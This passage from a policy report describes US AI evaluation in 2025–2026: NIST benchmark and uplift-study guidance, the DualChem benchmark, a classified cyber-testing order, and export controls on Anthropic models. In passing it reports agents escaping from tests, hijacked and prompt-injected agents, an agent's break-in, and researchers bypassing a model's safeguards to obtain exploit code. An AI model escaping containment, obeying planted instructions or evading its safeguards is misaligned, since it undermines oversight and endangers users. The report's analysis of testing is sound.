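A narrower gap can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after the guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agent. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 counted a refusal in a model's favor, and none measured how often a model refuses to help people repair the damage from an attack.

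## 2025 and 2026: NIST's guidance on how to test AI systems

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the American frontier depended on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. In 2025 and 2026, NIST worked on guidance to help testers make such choices well and report them clearly. Much of the guidance was still in draft in December 2026, and none of it binds private developers.

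### Benchmarks and error bars

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, its advice on benchmarks that a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the advice is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or independently evaluate AI systems.

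CAISI wants these testers to first define what they need to know and choose benchmarks that fit, then set up and run the evaluation, and finally analyze and report the results. If the report states, for example, which tools and how many tokens each model had, someone else can repeat the test.

CAISI took comments until 31 March but did not plan to publish them, so the public can't easily see what AI companies asked it to change. NIST's list of AI announcements, which runs to late November 2026, shows no final version.

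Researchers at Princeton University, who made their comment public, objected that the draft concentrates on what models can do and neglects how reliably they do it. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, but it has only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding in all ten. An attacker can keep trying until the agent succeeds, but a hospital can't, so it needs the agent to work every time. In their 2024 cyber tests, the American and British institutes reported how often models succeeded at least once over repeated attempts.

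CAISI has also complained that some published benchmark results omit error bars. NIST AI 800-3, a separate report on statistics, recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyze their results. NIST tried its preferred type of statistical model on results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases this type measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

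The right error bar depends on whether the score is meant to describe only the questions tested or the larger set they were drawn from. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right. Its score on those questions is 80 percent, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the model's success rate on that set could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 percent, so another model that scores 84 percent may be no better.

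Federal purchasing could make this advice matter more in practice. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support evaluations for USAi. This platform gives federal employees access to AI models, so developers who want their models on it have a reason to care how the government tests.

### Drafts for standards committees

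In 2025 NIST also began a project to write "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards bodies such as the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The project's first subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. A developer following a documentation standard would, for instance, record where its data came from and what its model is meant to do.

NIST gives its zero drafts to a standards committee, which can rewrite or reject them. An accepted text still has to pass the usual ballots before it becomes final. NIST also asks for public comments on its outlines, which gives some influence to people who can't spend years on a committee.

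This is a sensible strategy for a country with one vote. Committee members often find it easier to amend a decent draft than to start from nothing, so whoever writes the first draft can influence the final text without controlling it.

### Security controls and AI agents

NIST has long maintained a catalog of security controls, such as limits on who can log in, for federal computers. In August 2025, it proposed "control overlays" that would select and adapt these controls for AI. The proposal covered generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. For example, an agency that uses an AI agent to read email might have to prevent the agent from sending passwords to outsiders, even if the agent encounters a hidden instruction to do so.

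The August document was a concept paper, so it contained no finished controls. Overlays could eventually have more force than the benchmark guidance, because federal agencies already have to use NIST's security requirements.

A related document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Organizations would use it to protect their AI systems, defend themselves with AI and prepare for attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, then invited up to 500 people to each of several online working sessions to improve the next draft.

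NIST began its work on agents in January 2026 by asking industry for advice on security, as Collins (2026) reported in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*. The following month, CAISI launched an initiative on agent standards. It wants people to be able to adopt agents with confidence, and agents to act securely for their users and work with other systems. For example, if an agent orders office supplies, the seller needs to know whom it represents and how much it may spend. The initiative is a program of work, so developers do not yet have a standard to comply with.

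On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI, with a focus on agents. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Someone who corrupts training data, for example, needs different access from someone who hides instructions in an email. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and is meant to inform later standards. Shared terms would also help readers compare results, such as CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to be hijacked, which another laboratory can use only if it means the same thing by "hijacked".

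CAISSI also published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, after agents had escaped from several tests that summer.

### Why NIST hides the test data

Better reporting can't fix a benchmark whose answers have leaked. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's questions without having seen them, but half of the questions and answers were in its training data. If it memorized that half, it will score 80 percent. This can happen by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet.

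In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform for testing models on data the models' developers have never seen. NIST's testing division runs it, separately from CAISI. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), an outside organization supplies a private dataset and a meaningful task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models in an isolated environment. NIST used much the same method in 2019, when it ran face recognition software on government photos.

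NIST publishes each eligible model's name, scores and margin of error on a leaderboard, so a developer that enters a model can't hide bad results. Developers can choose not to enter, however, so the weakest models may never appear.

The first three tests on NIST's AI evaluation platform measure useful skills: analyzing images of quantum dots (tiny structures used in quantum research), genomic data and events in videos. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) nevertheless described the program as focused on safety. The platform started with results from only one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it has set no dates for its four phases of growth. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

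Outsiders can't check secret test questions for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST or the organization that supplied the data. CAISI is studying a partial solution with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software is meant to let evaluators test a model while its developer and the owners of the test data keep their material private. The two signed a research agreement in March 2026.

### DualChem

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. Experts selected its 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them (Alder, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests.

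Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered.

Answering such a question isn't necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask how to synthesize a compound are probably students or chemists. A model that refused them all would be useless in a laboratory. A second finding is more worrying, because it suggests that the models were bad at deciding which questions to refuse. Researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Madhu Sehwag, who led the work at Scale, said, "we actually don't see this dependency".

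Sehwag also described the work as a study of how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure that on its own, because no novices took part. Even the best model got a third of the questions wrong, and a novice might not notice which answers were wrong. A novice with a correct answer might also fail in the laboratory.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale built the test. Scale's role deserves scrutiny because it also sells data and evaluation services to AI companies. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025. Because Scale keeps the questions private to prevent models from learning them, the public has to trust it not to share them with its customers or with Meta, its largest investor.

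There is no evidence that Scale favored anyone, and few organizations have the experts to write 600 good chemistry questions. But the European Commission has to consider shared ownership before it hires an outside tester, and the same check would make sense here. CAISSI could also add its own questions and keep them from Scale.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told Alder that the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. He also said that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields. That would give the government more tests quickly but make it rely heavily on one supplier.

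### How to measure uplift

Measuring uplift directly requires people. CAISSI released its first draft on the subject, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It is not final. The most rigorous uplift studies resemble medical trials:

1. Researchers choose a task and decide in advance what counts as success. For a dangerous skill they use a safe substitute, such as growing a harmless microbe.
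2. They recruit people like the ones they are concerned about, for example adults with no laboratory training.
3. They divide these people into two groups at random. One group can use the model, and the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine.
4. Both groups get the same instructions and the same amount of time. The graders don't know who used the model.
5. The researchers subtract one success rate from the other and calculate the margin of error.

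Random assignment is the most important step. If people could choose their group, the more skilled ones might prefer the model, and researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies four established questions to AI trials: whether the numbers support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task represents the ability that matters, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. It adds a fifth principle, that others should be able to check and repeat the work.

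Suppose that 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 18 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 12 percentage points. The margin of error for a 95 percent interval is:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.12

The true uplift could therefore plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 24 points. The study's results are consistent with both a model that is nearly harmless and one that more than doubles a novice's chances.

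The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it to 6 points requires four times as many people, or 400 in each group. With 20 in each group, the margin would be about 26 points. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Researchers should choose the sample size before they start, based on the smallest effect they would not want to miss. The following table shows roughly how many people they need for an 80 percent chance that the 95 percent interval excludes zero:

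| Success without the model | Success with the model | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 30% | 195 |
| 18% | 23% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The last row is the most relevant to weapons. Very few novices would succeed at a hard and dangerous task, so even if their chances doubled, the change would be difficult to detect. Researchers can instead study easier steps that more people complete, but they then have to argue that help with those steps would also help with the whole task.

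Large trials also take time to organize, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time results are ready. Uplift studies do not measure what a model can do without a person. The OpenAI models that broke into UK AISI's hardest practice network worked alone, so a trial that measured only how much they helped human hackers could have understated the danger.

### Promotion and testing in one agency

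While writing these documents, NIST was also helping to spread AI through American industry. On 4 August 2026, it announced an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science to support the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The two agencies will work on AI for quantum science, biotechnology and new materials (Bennet, 2026, *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*).

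NIST is carrying out two projects for the mission through its Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure, which it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The manufacturing project is meant to speed up the development and use of AI in factories.

Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that in October, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed AI tools and computing worth $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium. The contributions go to the consortium, not to NIST's testers, but some of the companies whose models the center tests are now also major donors to a program that NIST supports.

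Combining the two roles has advantages. A factory is more likely to buy an AI system if it trusts the measurements of the system's performance, and engineers who help install such systems learn what a realistic test looks like. Companies may also share more with an agency they see as a partner. In a 2026 keynote, Schlenoff described NIST as a "neutral convener" of people with different views on AI and also emphasized the need to promote innovation.

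The classic example of this conflict of interest is the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of criticism that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. NIST's conflict is milder because it doesn't license AI models, so it can't approve a dangerous one. But it can avoid testing for an embarrassing problem or withhold a bad result.

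Fixed rules can prevent much of this. In the face recognition program, every developer took the same test and agreed in advance to publication, so NIST had little room to protect any of them. The new evaluation platform has similar rules, but the scope and publication of CAISI's tests of unreleased American models depend on agreements with the developers.

An agency can therefore both measure AI systems and promote the AI industry if, before seeing any results, it commits to its methods and to publishing what it finds. The case for separating the two roles is much stronger for a body that can delay a model, because its officials would have to weigh a danger against the success of an industry they were also supposed to help.

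## April to June 2026: Testing for cyber risk moves to national security agencies

While NIST was writing public guidance on how to test AI, the White House decided to classify the government's main test of AI hacking ability. In June 2026 President Trump chose the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead the work. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The three had to consult several other bodies, including NIST.

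### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos needed almost no human guidance to find thousands of serious software flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

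The same skill can repair software or break into it. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Outside evidence supported Anthropic's claims about the model, which the company had an obvious interest in making. The developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already fixed these two flaws, and in the same month UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

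The administration had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and Mythos demonstrated a cyber risk. It also threatened the financial industry, which had powerful allies in the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely dealt with AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns.

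Officials also saw from Mythos how little control they had, because Anthropic alone had decided who could use the model. When Anthropic planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The government had banned its own agencies from using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses, but officials were looking for a way around the ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

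By early May the White House was considering ideas it had recently rejected, a change Fortune (2026) called a "policy pirouette". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that risky models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

Mythos probably did more to speed up this change than to start it. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who said this work had begun before Mythos came out.

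### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

CAISI was expanding its own testing at the same time. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI now had access to unreleased models from five leading American developers, though participation was still voluntary.

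NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. This practice addresses a criticism of the access that testers had in 2024. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies could take part in the tests.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, but reports on only a handful were public. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

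### The order Trump would not sign in May

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives present. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

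Trump had just talked with David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and with Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system could become mandatory. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to require testing.

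The abandoned text, which leaked and appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, already made participation voluntary and ruled out a mandatory license. Its largest drawback was delay, because it gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and a developer that took part could fall behind one that didn't. Some in the industry also wondered whether they could share a model with allied governments during those 90 days, which would have mattered to UK AISI.

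Frazier and Rozenshtein thought an order was worth these drawbacks. They argued that without one, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no stable rules. Sacks's fear had some basis. The law firm Ropes & Gray later warned that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become expected practice.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. There were two notable changes:

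- The government's maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30.
- The draft told the lead agencies to consult NIST's director. The signed order tells them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director.

The second change brought a cabinet member into the discussion but gave NIST no new power. The first change was enough to make Sacks drop his opposition, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, thought Sacks had still lost, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

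### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 1 of the order, in the text on the White House's website, credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then says that advanced AI creates new national security concerns. Section 2 is about the government's own defenses and help for others who run important systems:

| Clause | Task | Who leads | Deadline |
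|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| 2(b) | Do the same for military systems | Defense secretary | 2 July |
| 2(c) | Issue binding directives for civilian agencies; expand AI-based defenses; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
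| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes | Treasury | 2 July |
| 2(e) | Look for existing grant money for detecting flaws with AI | White House budget office | 2 July |
| 2(f) | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

The Treasury was a surprising choice to lead the clearinghouse, because CISA and NIST usually do such work. CSIS attributed the choice to the importance of banks and to Bessent's early interest in Mythos. The choice also followed a dispute over who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding too slowly. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

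Section 3 created the testing system. Clause 3(a) required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities by 1 August and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the White House science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through NIST). CSIS saw the chief of staff's role as a sign that politics came before technical expertise, but the chief of staff's influence may be small because the national cyber director also had a role in the process.

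The NSA director makes the final decision, but the order is unclear about what that decision covers. It says the director makes "such a determination" right after a sentence about both the threshold and the designation of models, so the director could set the threshold, decide which models exceed it, or do both. Most commentators assume that the director at least decides which models are covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and the Defense Department. NIST is consulted about how the test works but not about this decision, and the order never mentions CAISI.

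Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House repeated the point on social media, writing, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

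Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people under existing criminal laws for using AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Under Section 5, the order is subject to available funds and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers dealt with the government, since five already had agreements with CAISI. The main difference for developers was who would do the testing and how much others would learn about it.

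### When the 30 days begin

The 30 days the order allows for government vetting come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. The 90 days in the May draft also came before that step. Many accounts of the order got this wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the government could vet models for up to a month before their "public release".

Suppose a company has an invented model called Heron, and the NSA director decides that its hacking abilities pass the threshold:

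| Date in 2026 | What happens | Limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company asks whether Heron is covered | None |
| 21 September | The NSA director decides that it is | None |
| 1 October | The government gets access to Heron | At most 30 days before the partners |
| 31 October | Banks, hospitals and other trusted partners get Heron | The company plans the date |
| 30 November | The company releases Heron to the public | None |

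The government gets Heron 60 days before the public, and the partners have 30 days to repair their systems. Under the common misreading, the government would get Heron only on 31 October, the same day as the partners. Under the May draft, the government could have had access from 2 August.

The order sets no minimum for either period, so the company could comply by giving the government three days with Heron and the partners one day.

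Thirty days is enough for many automated tests, and UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. But thirty days is much too short for a large study of how a model helps human hackers, and agencies may need some of that time just to understand an unfamiliar system. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments from experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of whom noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. He also wanted the framework to specify how developers should act on the findings, which the order does not do.

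### CAISI has to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

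The *Journal* linked the instruction to concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The objection had some merit, because CAISI's agreements already allowed classified tests with experts from other agencies.

The security argument for withholding results is reasonable for some findings. A report on an unreleased American model could help foreign spies decide what to steal, and a description of a working jailbreak could help criminals. The argument is much weaker for overall scores, which reveal little about how to carry out an attack. It is weakest for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and test those, so withholding CAISI's results would mostly hurt companies that lack the skill to run their own tests.

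On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Budd did not oppose the NSA's new role and praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He asked the administration to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests. His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

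CAISI published assessments of several Chinese models that summer, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) overstated the halt in November when it said that the center had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI published no comparable reports on new American models, which were the most capable in the world.

### What the NSA can do better

The NSA is well qualified for this work because it employs experts in breaking into and defending networks, and it has information about foreign hackers that it can't share with a civilian agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. A former official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that intelligence agencies had once needed "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, but that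 the government now felt ready to test models by itself.

VandeHei's claim is too strong. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and according to Transformer, many people thought it had some of the best technical talent in Washington. But CAISI had only about $15 million for the year, while UK AISI had almost six times as much. CISA was in a worse position to share the work. The Brennan Center reported that under Trump it had lost a third of its workforce and almost all of its top career staff.

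Secrecy also has technical advantages. Classified questions, like NIST's hidden test data, are unlikely to leak into training data, and a developer can't easily keep a model just below a threshold it doesn't know.

The NSA's expertise covers only some of the risks from AI, though, and the order covers only cyber abilities. It would not apply to a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the government to also consider biological and chemical dangers, and powerful models that companies use only internally.

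The agency also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it can use the same flaws that banks and hospitals need to fix. Ropes & Gray pointed out that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

### One official, one secret threshold

The most serious objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no qualified expert outside the process can catch a mistake. A test that is too easy could make an ordinary model look dangerous and delay it needlessly, and a badly designed test could miss a dangerous model. In either case, the company might never learn the reason for the result, and the public could not tell that it was wrong.

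The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. The centers would assess the evaluations, and the government would keep the final decision. This would take extra time, a real drawback when the review lasts at most 30 days, but much of the checking could happen before any particular model arrives.

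The proposal would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them. A center that depends on the department for contracts might hesitate to criticize the NSA's test. Congress could reduce this problem by letting another department choose the assessors or by having them report to congressional committees with access to classified information.

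The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order contains none. Early access to a model could give one security company an advantage over another, and Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that officials could use the selection to pick winners. Publishing the criteria should be easy, because a rule about which hospitals or banks qualify would not reveal how the NSA tests a model.

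The administration chose much more secrecy than the order required. The order classifies the test but not the voluntary framework. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD later refused to release key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

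VandeHei reported that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing their release. He compared the system to "a secret regulatory regime". Sacks had feared that voluntary testing would turn into regulation, while Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared government control without settled rules. VandeHei's report suggests that both fears were partly justified.

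The government could keep its test questions and working attacks secret and still publish a model's overall results once the model is on the market. UK AISI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra, and it also disclosed its own mistake with the router. If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, outsiders would not know to discount the result.

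## June to November 2026: Restricted model releases and an unpublished testing framework

Agencies had until 1 August to build the voluntary testing system that Trump ordered on 2 June, but the administration began controlling releases before then. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited a launch to customers the government had approved.

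### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had classifiers that blocked potentially dangerous cyber requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched the models off for everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for the government's records. Its *Complaint* (2026) puts the time from directive to worldwide shutdown at ninety minutes.

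The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable did not deny attackers any new capability. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though it says Amazon and the government helped review the evidence.

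The government still had a reason to worry about Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing the same abilities. A jailbreak that removed all the safeguards would have been an emergency, but the one Amazon found seems to have been much narrower.

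### Is using a model an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but applying one to an AI model was new.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The restriction was much broader than that rule because it covered every foreign person, including an engineer in Canada.

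It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer, but does not receive the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power.

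The department's best reply is that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities without transferring its weights. This can happen through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

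The decision also involved fewer departments than an ordinary license application, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department dropped the controls a week later, so a court may never have to rule on that argument.

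### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the restriction on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. These partners were American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The public version, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

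Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It agreed to work toward a shared voluntary industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

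### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, ONCD and the science office, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

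On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company argued that this process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others.

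The limits ended with a public launch on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the launch (Fortune (2026)).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | License requirement for any foreign person | Request for a limited launch |
| Stated legal basis | Export control law and regulations | None, since OpenAI agreed |
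| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Access during the restriction | None at first; some US organizations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 approved companies at first |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June; Fable back on 1 July | 9 July |
| CAISI's part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model before the public launch |

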